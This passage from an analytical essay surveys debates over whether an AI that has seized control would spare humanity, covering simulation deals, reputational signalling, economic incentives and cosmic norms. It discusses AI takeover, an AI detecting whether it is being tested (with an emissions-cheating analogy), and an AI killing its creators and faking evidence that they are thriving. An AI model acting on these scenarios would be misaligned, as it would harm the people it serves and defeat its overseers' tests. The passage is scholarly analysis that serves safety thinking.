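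Greenblatt answers that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, and that civilisations should likewise agree before they know which of them are competent. He imagines a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of coming to own a galaxy. At the age of ten, most people would promise a millionth of that galaxy, if they get it, in return for excellent health care if they don't.

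Greenblatt then applies the idea to all the civilisations that would look about as competent to Soares as ours does. He takes Soares to think that each has an 85 per cent chance of losing control. These failures will be correlated, because alignment may be hard for everyone. But Greenblatt expects more than 0.1 per cent of these civilisations to keep control even in the worst tenth of possibilities. By the condition above, each civilisation that keeps control would then have to set aside only about a thousand planets. His own guess for that worst tenth is 30 per cent, though he says he hasn't thought about it carefully.

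Soares thinks the failures may be much more correlated than this. If alignment is too hard for one civilisation at our level, it may be too hard for practically all of them, and almost everyone in the pool would then be a claimant. He also compares Greenblatt's deal to a contract that is void if anyone reads the small print, since it appeals only to those who have not yet worked out how competent they are. A competent civilisation would be suspicious of such a contract and could spend its insurance budget better. For instance, if it feared that some of its citizens might launch an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would want and offer it a deal directly.

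Another participant in the debate replied that the party to the contract would be the aligned AI a civilisation might later build, not the civilisation itself. This AI can easily set aside how competent its makers were, because their competence is not part of its own reasoning. That removes some of the suspicion about the contract's detailed terms, but the AI will still join only if the values its makers gave it favour this kind of insurance.

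Even members of the pool who want to help may not pay the AI. Soares suggests that they could recreate the lost people in their own simulation. This would save the resources needed to deal with the AI, and he doubts that working out whom to recreate would be much harder than working out what the AI wants. The AI would then get nothing for sparing the original people, who would die. This will not satisfy those who, like Matolcsi, want people left physically alive, but everyone else could feel that they had helped while using fewer resources.

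### Could the AI answer with simulations of its own?

Lucius Bushnaq, also an AI safety researcher, objects that the AI can use the same trick. Let *p* be the small probability that humans win, and *s* the number of simulations they run if they do. An AI that wins can also simulate its younger self, in worlds where nobody pays for restraint. If it runs *S* of these simulations, a young AI should put the probability that humans are simulating it at about

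*ps* / (*ps* + *S* + 1).

To keep this probability at a low level *p*′, the victorious AI needs to run only about *S* = *ps*/*p*′ simulations. For example, if humans have one chance in a thousand of winning and would run a billion simulations, the AI can reduce the probability to 1 per cent by running a hundred million.

Bushnaq doubts that such an arms race would ever be necessary, because he thinks ordinary bargaining already determines the result. If sparing humanity takes an amount *c* of the AI's resources, the winners have to offer about *c*/*p* in return, since they exist only with probability *p*. They can offer at most everything they have, so if a winning civilisation and a winning AI each control resources *R*, *c* can be at most about *pR*. This limits the creators' share to roughly their chance of having won. He compares this to two people who may fight over a pie. The weaker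 one can expect a slice in proportion to her chance of winning, and pretending to be many people will not make it bigger. Humanity would survive for only a year, rather than a billion years, if that is all its share could support.

This limit follows from the condition derived earlier, with *p* in place of *w*. But the counter-simulations achieve less than Bushnaq's figures suggest. In a simulation run by the victorious AI, the young AI receives the same whether or not it spares the humans, so these simulations don't affect the comparison. By sparing them, it still gains *psk* planets and loses 1 − *p*, however large *S* is. The counter-simulations would sway only an AI that acts on the most probable hypothesis instead of weighing what is at stake under each.

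The victorious AI could affect the comparison by rewarding its younger selves for taking everything. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to outbid humans, since some humans will give up many planets to save one, which an AI with linear values will not do. A paperclip maximiser also cannot really reward a copy of itself with planets, because it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway.

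However, an AI that cares about its own survival can reward its copies. It could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth and give every copy eternal life, the possibility Nelson raised in 2007. Matolcsi says he does not know how to reason about this strategy. He still expects such an AI to leave the humans alive, because it would give up very little by doing so and would benefit if it turned out to be in a simulation run by humans.

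Greenblatt accepts that the creators' chance of winning limits their share, but thinks the limit leaves them more than enough. He guesses that a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources would be enough to keep it from killing people, and that naturally evolved species, rather than AIs that replaced them, control about half of everything. Even if they controlled only a thousandth, they could easily offer enough. He and Bushnaq therefore disagree mainly about the size of *p*, and about whether other evolved species would trade to save humans as well as themselves.

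### Can an AI tell that its world is real?

Matolcsi thinks it very unlikely that a young AI could tell whether it was in a simulation. It would have only just become capable of taking over one planet, while its simulators would control galaxies. They could alter its sensor data and even its thoughts, and it wouldn't know what physics or computers exist outside its world. One sceptic about Nelson's version replied that the more detail an AI learns about its world, the less likely it is that someone has faked all of it. He also cited carmakers whose engine software could detect emissions tests and reduce emissions only during them. He was sure that software trained to do well both in tests and on the road would have learned to do the same without any dishonest engineer. But those tests followed a standard procedure, and nobody had tried to make them indistinguishable from driving.

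Another commenter argued that simulators who have to guess what other worlds are like would mostly produce worlds with visibly unrealistic physics, so an AI in a perfectly ordinary world has some evidence that its world is real. The AI could also look for direct evidence, for example by running computations that would take enormous computing power to simulate. Matolcsi's rules forbid looking for such evidence until the AI has bound itself. An AI that breaks the rules may learn that its world is real, but if it is in a simulation, it loses the reward.

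The simulators' scruples could also reveal which worlds are real. If they refused to simulate conscious AIs, any conscious AI would know that its world was real. Matolcsi concludes that the simulators must be willing to create conscious AIs. But he would not create one that was permanently miserable and could never be glad that it existed. Such an AI could infer that nobody like Matolcsi was simulating it, and might then kill everyone. He accepts this risk because he thinks creating such an AI on purpose would be worse.

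An AI might also calculate, by reasoning alone, that civilisations like its creators' practically never succeed at alignment, which would leave almost no winners to simulate it. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could tamper with this calculation inside their simulations so that it always gave the humans poor odds. A real AI that got the same answer could then not rely on it. He is unsure whether it would be ethical to interfere with a mind in this way. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, a 2025 proposal, extends the idea to simulators that alter the apparent laws of logic. The AI could then not fully trust even an apparent proof that it had nothing to fear or hope for from anyone stronger.

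The AI may therefore be unable to rule out a test, but it also needs a reason to think that a test is probable enough to matter. By the condition above, that depends on how many such simulations there are and how much their operators offer. If alignment is impossible for civilisations like ours, none of them are running any, and the AI would have to rely on more capable species choosing to simulate less capable ones. The tampering would also have to be selective, because an AI that distrusts all of its reasoning has no more reason to believe the simulation argument than to believe the proof that contradicts it.

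Some of these texts are meant as evidence for the AI. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly to show a future AI that some humans would really carry out the scheme. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses such an AI and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans. According to this argument, the simulation has an unknown number of levels, so an AI that escaped from one could not be sure it had reached the real world. An AI will also be able to think of simulators who want it to do something quite different, though Matolcsi doubts many of them will seem as likely as successful humans.

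### What would the simulators owe the people inside?

A convincing simulation of Earth appears to contain billions of people, many of whom suffer and all of whom live through an AI takeover. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators do everything they can to ensure that everyone they create is eventually glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to have no conscious experience, or to be characters played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If an AI could notice the difference, the simulators would have to create real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through. He acknowledges that not everyone believes every harm can be compensated for.

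Matolcsi also applies the argument to our own world. A person knows that she is conscious, which an AI cannot verify, and this gives her some evidence that she isn't in a simulation whose inhabitants lack consciousness. But he still thinks it quite likely that we live in some kind of simulation.

No actor can play the AI, so Matolcsi thinks the simulators have obligations to it even if it fails the test. This is one reason he would let an uncooperative AI keep running on a server. He also thinks this keeps the offer from being a threat, because the AI is better off than if nobody had created it. Soares disagrees. He thinks that if an AI cares about its own experiences, and gives more weight to those that more of its copies have, it should treat a plan to create vast numbers of simulated copies as a threat and ignore it.

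The number of people inside the simulations depends on what kind of AI the surviving civilisations want to influence. To persuade an ideal expected-utility maximiser, they could run a handful of simulations and offer it a large reward in each. To persuade an AI that takes the possibility of being in a simulation seriously only when it is the most likely explanation of what it sees, they would have to run more simulations than there are real worlds. They would also have to create billions of people in each simulation, unless they can do without conscious inhabitants.

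## Would restraint towards its creators convince anyone the AI later meets?

Simulators can watch how an AI behaves because they run the world it lives in. A civilisation that meets the AI in space has to rely on whatever evidence it can find, which may include evidence of how the AI treated its creators. Concern for its ordinary reputation could therefore give even an AI that follows CDT a reason for restraint.

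According to this argument, other civilisations are likely to appear, and an expanding AI is likely to meet some of them. They will want to know whether they can trust it. If it wiped out its makers, these civilisations may conclude that it takes whatever it can, and then attack it or exclude it from alliances and trade. A superintelligence still loyal to its own makers might want to punish it. Creators who are alive and well would be proof that the AI can live alongside something weaker. The AI can't recover this proof after killing them, so it should avoid harming them while it doesn't know whom it will meet.

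In an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, Chakrabarti (2025) considers whether an AI could destroy humans and re-create them if they turned out to be useful. He thinks that this might take more resources than leaving them alone, and that the new humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI.

Because killing is irreversible, the AI has a reason to delay killing its creators, but not to spare them permanently. It can still kill them later, once it has learned more about who else exists. Keeping only scans of their brains, as Soares imagined, would not show anyone that the AI had held back.

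### How soon would it meet anyone?

The usual reason to expect such meetings is the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) set out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A grabby civilisation spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another one displaces it. A civilisation like ours, which sees no sign of aliens, cannot arise inside its territory.

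In the model, life has to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* grows in proportion to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilisations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees no others must arise before then.

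They estimate three quantities from observation:

- **The number of hard steps.** Hard steps that happen to fit into a limited period tend to divide it evenly. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle value.
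- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They treat humanity's date as a typical one for the birth of such a civilisation.
- **How fast they expand.** If they expanded slowly, we should see huge altered regions in the sky. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, almost anyone close enough for us to see would already have arrived and prevented us from existing. The empty sky therefore points to high speeds, probably above half the speed of light.

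From these figures, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If there are six steps and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is about 1 per cent.

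An AI that wants to show its creators to strangers may therefore have to keep them alive for longer than Earth stays habitable. The meeting would happen at the edge of the AI's territory, perhaps hundreds of millions of light-years from Earth. The model does not predict how the strangers will behave. Hanson and colleagues mention fighting and peaceful borders as possibilities, but do not say which is more likely.

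### Could the model be wrong?

Astrophysicist David Kipping objects that nobody knows whether there were any hard steps. He thinks small stars may be unable to support creatures like us, which would explain our early date without a deadline. He also thinks civilisations almost never become grabby. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so if intelligent life is common among them, the chance that it ever expands visibly must be extraordinarily small, even though expansion looks technically possible and there are obvious pressures towards it. Astrophysicist Avi Loeb considers the energy and shielding needed for such speeds unrealistic. Hanson answers that the speed is inferred from the empty sky, and that these aliens would be millions of years ahead of us.

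Mills, Macalady and colleagues challenge the same assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They propose that each major step in evolution happened fairly quickly once the environment allowed it, for instance after oxygen levels rose. Hanson grants in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this could be true of any particular step. But he thinks it doesn't explain why we see no alien civilizations, and makes it a coincidence that the intervals between the steps are about as long as the time Earth has left.

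Researchers also disagree about what our own existence implies. Olson and Ord, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), apply the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, to a related model. This assumption can make one almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations within reach, whereas a rival principle based on how typical we are can leave one about 85 per cent confident that there are none. Tristan Cook has argued that the case from human earliness is faulty, because our appearance on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that there were few hard steps. Hanson responds in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this follows only if one has left out the deadline, and that Cook's starting assumptions favour few steps and short-lived planets.

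These disputes matter less than they might seem to for an AI deciding whether to spare one planet, because even a 15 per cent chance of a meeting is far larger than the share of its resources needed to spare it. It would matter more if the aliens were hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines may expand without leaving traces visible across intergalactic distances. The empty sky would then be weak evidence that nobody is nearby, and the AI could not count on hundreds of millions of years passing before anyone noticed what it had done.

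### Why a cheap signal proves little

Suppose the strangers do check. Economists who study signalling ask when an act can reveal a hidden quality of whoever performs it. Here, the hidden quality is whether the AI is trustworthy and keeps agreements, or is ruthless and breaks them when it would benefit. Restraint tells the two apart only if a ruthless AI would lose more by holding back than it would gain from being trusted, while a trustworthy AI would still find restraint worthwhile.

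Sparing Earth is unlikely to convince anyone the AI later meets that it isn't ruthless. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would use about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, and says the man would refuse. A reputation for restraint would give the AI something in return for the sunlight, but a ruthless AI would want that reputation too, so it would have the same reason to spare Earth.

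Suppose that sparing Earth takes a billionth of an AI's resources, whether or not the AI is trustworthy. Suppose also that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of meeting someone who checks whether it spared its creators, and that being trusted would then save it 1 per cent of its resources, perhaps because it would need less defence. The expected gain is a thousandth of its resources, a million times what it gives up by sparing Earth. Trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs would therefore both spare Earth, so observers who thought that 30 per cent of AIs were trustworthy before they saw the living creators should still think so afterwards.

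An AI might still spare its creators, even if nobody would trust it more for doing so, because killing them could make it stand out. Most job applicants similarly wear a clean shirt because a dirty one would count against them, even though a clean one proves little. But the opposite pattern can also sustain itself. If observers expect every AI to have killed its creators, they have no special reason to shun one that did, so no AI gains by sparing them. Signalling theory alone doesn't determine which expectation will prevail.

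Even restraint that takes few resources might show that an AI is extremely patient. If the meeting is 500 million years away, an AI that discounts the future by more than about three parts in a hundred million per year would not give up even a billionth of its resources today for the sake of its reputation. Observers could therefore infer that an AI which spared its creators for that reason discounts the future more slowly. Patient partners have more reason to keep long agreements, but a patient AI can also be ruthless and wait a very long time for the best moment to attack.

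### What would make restraint more informative?

Defenders of the argument suggest that the AI could give its creators more, since a philanthropist who gives away a tiny part of a fortune proves little about his character. In the example above, the expected gain from being trusted is 0.1 per cent of the AI's resources, so a ruthless AI would give up no more than that. Suppose observers trust only AIs that have given their creators 0.15 per cent. A trustworthy AI might regard half of that as no loss, because it places some value on its creators' interests. Its net loss would then be 0.075 per cent, which is less than the expected gain, so it would give the 0.15 per cent. A ruthless AI would lose the full 0.15 per cent, so it wouldn't.

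Observers can now tell the two apart, but the creators of the ruthless AI are worse off than before. Their AI would lose more than it gained by meeting the new standard, so it has no reputational reason to leave them even one planet. The AI that does meet the standard already cares somewhat about its creators. Creators whose AI cares nothing for them should therefore hope that observers set a very low standard.

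Restraint could also be more convincing if it comes early. Just after the takeover, Earth is most of what the AI has, and leaving it alone may slow the AI's expansion. An impatient AI minds this delay more than a patient one, so early restraint is better evidence of patience than sparing a planet after filling a galaxy. The creators are also more likely to benefit from early restraint, since most of the danger to them comes at the start.

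The best evidence of character would be a sacrifice the AI made when it expected no observer, because it could not have been trying to impress anyone. But a superintelligence can rarely be sure that nobody will find out, and observers would also need to know what it had believed at the time. Open letters such as Chakrabarti's tell the AI in advance that aliens may judge it, which makes its restraint weaker evidence of character, though perhaps more likely.

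Chakrabarti also considers an audience that the AI would create itself. Because signals travel no faster than light, an AI spread over many galaxies can't closely control its distant parts, and these may develop goals of their own. He suggests that by sparing its makers, the AI could help establish a norm that protects it from the agents it makes. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip maximiser might limit its own growth because it could not control the AIs to which it delegated the work. The AI's descendants are more certain to exist than aliens are. However, the AI can design them, and building them to be loyal seems a more direct protection than setting them a good example.

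### Could the AI fake it?

An AI could kill its creators and fabricate evidence that they were thriving, or alter them so that they appeared content. If faking is easy and checking is hard, observers will stop giving any weight to evidence that the creators are alive and well, and the AI will lose its reason to keep them alive. Defenders of the argument concede that this is one of its weaker points and that they have no strong reply. They suggest that an honest AI would try to make the facts easy to check, for example by inviting inspectors and keeping durable records.

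Chakrabarti is more hopeful because he thinks aliens might be able to tell surviving humans from re-created ones, either from radio signals they have picked up or because they are already watching Earth. Light from before the takeover would reach them before an AI that expands at half the speed of light. But our broadcasts would be extremely faint from hundreds of millions of light-years away, and they would show only that humans once existed. Inspectors travelling from the frontier would take hundreds of millions of years to reach Earth, which would give the AI plenty of time to prepare.

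On the other hand, the small sacrifice that makes restraint a poor signal also means the AI would save very little by faking it. With the figures used above, killing the creators and faking restraint would gain the AI a billionth of its resources and put an expected thousandth at risk. Even if faking took no resources, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below one in a million.

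This calculation gives an AI more reason to keep its creators alive than to treat them well. Free humans might build a rival AI or side with the strangers, so an AI may see more advantage in controlling them than in killing them. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (2023), the letter by Miller, Häggström and colleagues on which Chakrabarti's is based, doubts that such arguments would give an AI reason to keep human lives worth living. An observer who wants only to see living humans would give it no such reason.

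### Why not inspect the AI's mind?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that advanced AIs may not have to guess whether they can trust one another. They might read each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. If this works, others can check an AI's trustworthiness directly instead of inferring it from past conduct. An AI that read its counterpart's mind and found no interest in how anyone treats their creators would also lose its reason to spare its own creators.

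Defenders reply that opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous. It could expose abilities, goals and weaknesses to a more advanced rival, which might itself display a false mind. Living creators are outside evidence, and neither side has to make itself vulnerable to provide it. This reply is only partly convincing, because a rival that could fake an entire mind under examination could presumably also fake a planet of contented creators, and building a third AI together may not require either side to reveal everything.

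The defenders have a better answer, which is that the AI has to decide how to treat its creators long before it knows whether anyone will be able to inspect it. Restraint can therefore be a precaution that takes few resources, in case inspection turns out to be impossible. Inspection could even favour the creators if the inspector cares about them, because it would reveal whether the AI spared them willingly or only for appearances. An AI that expected to be inspected could not rely on pretending.

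### Why would the observers care?

Whoever the AI later meets might consider its creators irrelevant. People have found honeybees useful without giving them a say in human affairs. How a country treats animals rarely decides whether others trade or go to war with it, though they sometimes object, as Australia does to Japanese whaling. Defenders of the argument accept that humans may not matter in bargaining between superintelligences, or that their actual welfare may come second to other concerns. A superintelligence the AI meets may also have destroyed its own creators, and would then have no obvious reason to hold the same act against another.

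*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humanity send a message in advance, asking aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well and promising to do the same for any AI the aliens create. Even if no aliens received it, the message would enter the AI's training data and might lead it to take aliens more seriously.

The promise is weakest when humanity needs help, because people who have lost control of their AI can't reward or punish anyone else's. Aliens who answered the appeal would be doing a favour with little prospect of repayment. The proposal could still work on aliens who already sympathise with defeated creators, or who belong to a group of civilisations with shared norms. Other aliens may care more about whether the AI keeps agreements with its equals, and they may learn little about that from how it treats beings it never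 needed to bargain with.

### Might the AI need its creators' work?

Even if nobody outside cares about the creators, they might still be useful to the AI. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economists' theories of predatory rulers to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own and produce. It can buy the zinc or take it. If humans can punish theft with less loss to themselves than the theft would cause them, the AI buys the zinc.

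Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong rivals control neighbouring territory. Humans can move part of their production to a rival that steals less. If the AI takes everything, it gets a large amount *S* once and a smaller amount *s* in each later period. If it takes only part, it gets *T* every time, where *T* lies between the other two. Let *δ* be the value it places on a unit in the next period compared with one now. It prefers to take only part when

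*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI holds back as long as *δ* is at least one half.

The same condition applies when there are no rivals and humans can't leave. In this case, later income falls because people who lose everything have less reason or ability to produce. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output. A patient AI therefore taxes them, and may bind itself to a fixed rate to encourage them to produce more. In his bleakest case, the AI can take from humans only once. Humans produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson concludes that full predation requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail at once.

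These results assume that the AI gets more by taxing human producers than by doing without them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than humans at everything may prefer to leave zinc production to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. But this is a reason to trade with existing people who have their own resources. It doesn't show that keeping them is the best use of those resources if machines could produce more with the same land and energy.

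If human labour is worthless to the AI, the argument fails. Suppose the AI can take everything, then run the mines with machines and get 7 units in each later period instead of 2. The condition becomes 3*δ* ≥ 4, which no AI with *δ* below one can satisfy, however patient. Rivals would have no reason to compete for humans who produce nothing they want. The humans could not take Earth's matter with them, or get paid in advance by threatening to stop work.

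Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that humans might pay it to reduce any harm it does as a side effect. But an AI that doesn't need human labour could still want the planet humans live on. And if it could take anything humans own, it is unclear what they could pay it with.

Thompson's argument is therefore most plausible in the early period, when the AI still depends on human industry. Even then, the creators might not be free, since Thompson accepts that the same incentives could lead a slave-owner to keep his slaves healthy enough to work. The reputational argument doesn't require the creators to produce anything, because any reward comes from others, but those others must care how the AI treated its creators.

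## What would stronger entities want, and would they want restraint?

Simulators, distant trading partners and civilisations that the AI meets in space could all reward it for sparing its creators, but only if they want creators spared. Few writers have asked what beings far more powerful than us would want. Those who have asked mostly look for norms that almost any advanced civilisation would have reason to share, then consider whether those norms would protect the weak.

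### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft in outline form, defines the "cosmic host" as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate in the cosmos as a whole, including any other universes. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom concludes that a host probably exists.

Bostrom gives three main grounds for this: our world may be a simulation, the universe may be infinite, and some physical theories, including versions of cosmic inflation and string theory, allow for a vast number of other universes. The universe is infinite if space is flat or open, roughly uniform and does not loop back on itself. The part we can observe gives much weaker support, since he thinks it arguably unlikely that anyone else lives there.

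The effect of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is harder to assess. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether there will be a simulator who runs vast numbers of simulations of worlds like ours. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 per cent, setting aside the self-indication assumption. If both outcomes happen, in different branches, the simulations certainly exist, and nearly everyone in our position is inside one. An AI that reasoned this way would be more confident that it had a simulator to please. But the expected amount of simulated life, weighted by branch, is the same in both cases, so an AI that values outcomes impersonally may have no reason to act differently.

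The host may be unable to reach some regions and may choose not to interfere in others. Bostrom compares the second case to parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm. They could guarantee this with an injection, but they hold back out of respect for the child's autonomy. Through acausal trade, the host can still influence agents it does not control. For instance, it can make paperclips in its own galaxy if it predicts that a paperclip maximiser elsewhere will behave as the host wishes. One side may be far richer than the other, and whether the trade helps the creators depends on what the richer side asks for.

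### Reasons to comply

Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that the host may affect us, or things we care about, depending on how we behave. Even an AI that gives no weight to humans could act on this reason, as long as the host can affect something the AI values.

The moral reasons for complying are that cosmic norms might be part of what morality consists of, that ordinary duties of deference might extend to the host, and that the host might know more about morality than we do, as it does about almost everything else. Bostrom's examples of deference include a guest who follows house rules that seem odd, and a traveller in a sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because everyone else has asked for it, even though he is strong enough to get his way. A paperclip maximiser could accept all of this and still not care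 what is moral. Bostrom likewise says in an appendix that one may expect superintelligences to comply where the reasons are prudential, but that compliance for moral reasons may require an AI with moral motives.

Some of the prudential reasons may also stop applying. Bostrom notes that they can depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better informed civilisation might no longer have. Similarly, players on Oesterheld's donation ladder lose their reason to cooperate once they know their positions.

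Bostrom thinks AI designers have reason to build a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and contributes to the common good. He does not predict that an AI which turns out badly will become one. Cosmic norms may let a good citizen use some of its resources for its own purposes, however idiosyncratic. This would make compliance more attractive to a paperclip maximiser, which could obey the host and still turn its share into paperclips.

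However, the description of a good citizen doesn't mention creators in particular. How much they count would depend on how the host weighs different interests, and Bostrom lists several conceivable schemes. Eight billion defeated humans might count for a lot under "one person one vote", but they would count for almost nothing under "one joule of free energy one vote". In an earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), he treats concern for creators as an additional aim. Designers may want their AI to look after humanity in its old age as well as to be a good citizen, and he thinks even a little of this concern might help humanity a lot.

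The host could even side with the AI. Bostrom points out that if alignment failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might welcome another failure. If failures instead produce many competing goals that require unlimited resources, the host may prefer us to succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. But these preferences concern which AI gets built, and they leave open what the host would want done with creators who have already failed.

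### How would the norms form?

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), which also reports some early tests on language models, presents Bostrom's case as a ladder of assumptions, each of which depends on those below it:

1. Some version of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate over very large distances.
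3. They have stable preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale.
4. Some of these preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence can discover what the preferences are.

If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. For the creators to benefit, the preferences must also favour restraint.

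The post distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing. It then considers three ways norms could form.

Civilisations that meet could negotiate, trade or fight until they settle on rules, as states do on Earth. But if they meet only at the edges of their territories, their rules might cover only what they can verify there. Such rules would do little to protect creators whose home planet lies deep inside the AI's territory.

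Powerful civilisations could also influence regions they do not administer, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did. This tends to take fewer resources than direct rule. Because messages between stars take so long, the parties would have to agree on general policies in advance instead of bargaining over each case. A civilisation that cared about defeated creators could use this influence to protect them, but one with other goals would use it to pursue those instead.

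In the remaining case, the civilisations have no contact. They model one another and adopt the policies they expect the others to adopt. The post treats this as the most speculative of the three, because very different civilisations might have different decision theories and background assumptions, which would make their models of one another unreliable.

### Rules that strangers could work out

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, is more hopeful that civilisations could share norms without contact. Critch thinks two civilisations could reach an acausal bargain by reasoning about each other, with much less computation than in the usual story, where they simulate each other simulating each other. They could also save effort by working out what distant civilisations broadly value and producing that, so that many would reward them at once. They could then settle on norms for everyone and refuse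 certain trades with those who break them. Critch believes moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

The reasoning looks circular, because each civilisation supports a norm only after reflecting on whether others who reflect in the same way will support it. Critch answers this with Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* be the statement that everyone upholds the norm, and let *T* be the sentence "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Suppose everyone upholds the norm if *T* is provable.

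1. If *x* is true, then *T* is true as well, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. A proof of *x* would therefore give a proof of *T*. By the supposition, everyone would then uphold the norm, so *x* would be true.
3. This shows that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. That is *T* itself, so *T* now has a proof.
4. By the supposition again, everyone upholds the norm.

The lemma shows that agents who reason this way do not get stuck in an endless regress. But it would apply equally well to a norm of destroying the weak, so the choice of norm needs a separate argument.

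Critch expects respect for boundaries to be one of the shared norms. He uses "boundary" to mean whatever keeps a system roughly separate from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Critch thinks strangers everywhere are likely to arrive at this idea because living and thinking beings need boundaries to exist and function. He also expects that no shared norm will require a species to die out, since most existing species want to exist and would not have agreed to one.

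An AI that followed these norms would presumably not exterminate its creators. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, and he tells readers not to expect a solution to AI safety. The norm against crossing boundaries without consent is also hard to apply after a takeover, because the AI has already broken it. Read strictly, the norm would require the AI to hand back control, which is far more than leaving its creators one planet. Restraint after the takeover would help the AI's standing only if others gave partial credit for it. Human norms sometimes work like this. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war regardless of which side started the war.

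One commenter on Critch's essay doubts that the norm would appeal to the powerful, since an all-powerful being that knows it has no equal probably has no interest in cooperating. The commenter thinks such a being is probably impossible, but expects interest in cooperation to fall as power rises. Uncertainty about rank reduces this effect, as do ideas of pride and honour that lead some beings to punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. The commenter sees no reason why these factors should exactly offset the difference in power, and would give more weight to the norms of the powerful, though slightly less than in proportion to their power.

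Others question whether humans would be covered. A reviewer of the essay suggests that we may not be advanced enough to count, or that our treatment of animals may already have disqualified us. The reviewer also warns that distant civilisations may share concerns that nobody on Earth could guess, such as a hatred of logarithmic spirals. Another sceptic argues that people respect each other's boundaries because breaching them risks damaging retaliation, a risk an AI no longer runs once it has defeated its creators.

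### From a common answer to common practice

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), a follow-up by Critch, argues more fully for particular norms. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but can't settle on a time or place, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each looks for the answer the other will expect, so an option only a little more obvious than the rest becomes much more likely to be chosen. Economists call such an option a Schelling point. Critch imagines putting a moral question to intelligent beings from all over the cosmos, who all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer.

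He argues that if the question were whether stealing is good or bad, most respondents would answer "bad". Any civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls which resources, and it is hard to describe one that could function while openly endorsing theft. The same reasoning applies between groups, and between groups of groups, so civilisations that extend the norm to larger scales should tend to grow. Respondents would notice that the case for "bad" is short and the case for "good" is contrived, and so would converge on "bad". An exact tie is very unlikely unless something pushes the answers towards 50 per cent.

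If the argument also works for "sparing those you have defeated is good", a weak tendency in favour of restraint could become a strong consensus, but only about what to answer. Critch stresses that beings can recognise a norm without endorsing or following it, and that a norm might be the common answer even if about 99 per cent of them do not follow it. The AI would need to know how many beings would spend resources on rewarding restraint, which the thought experiment does not estimate.

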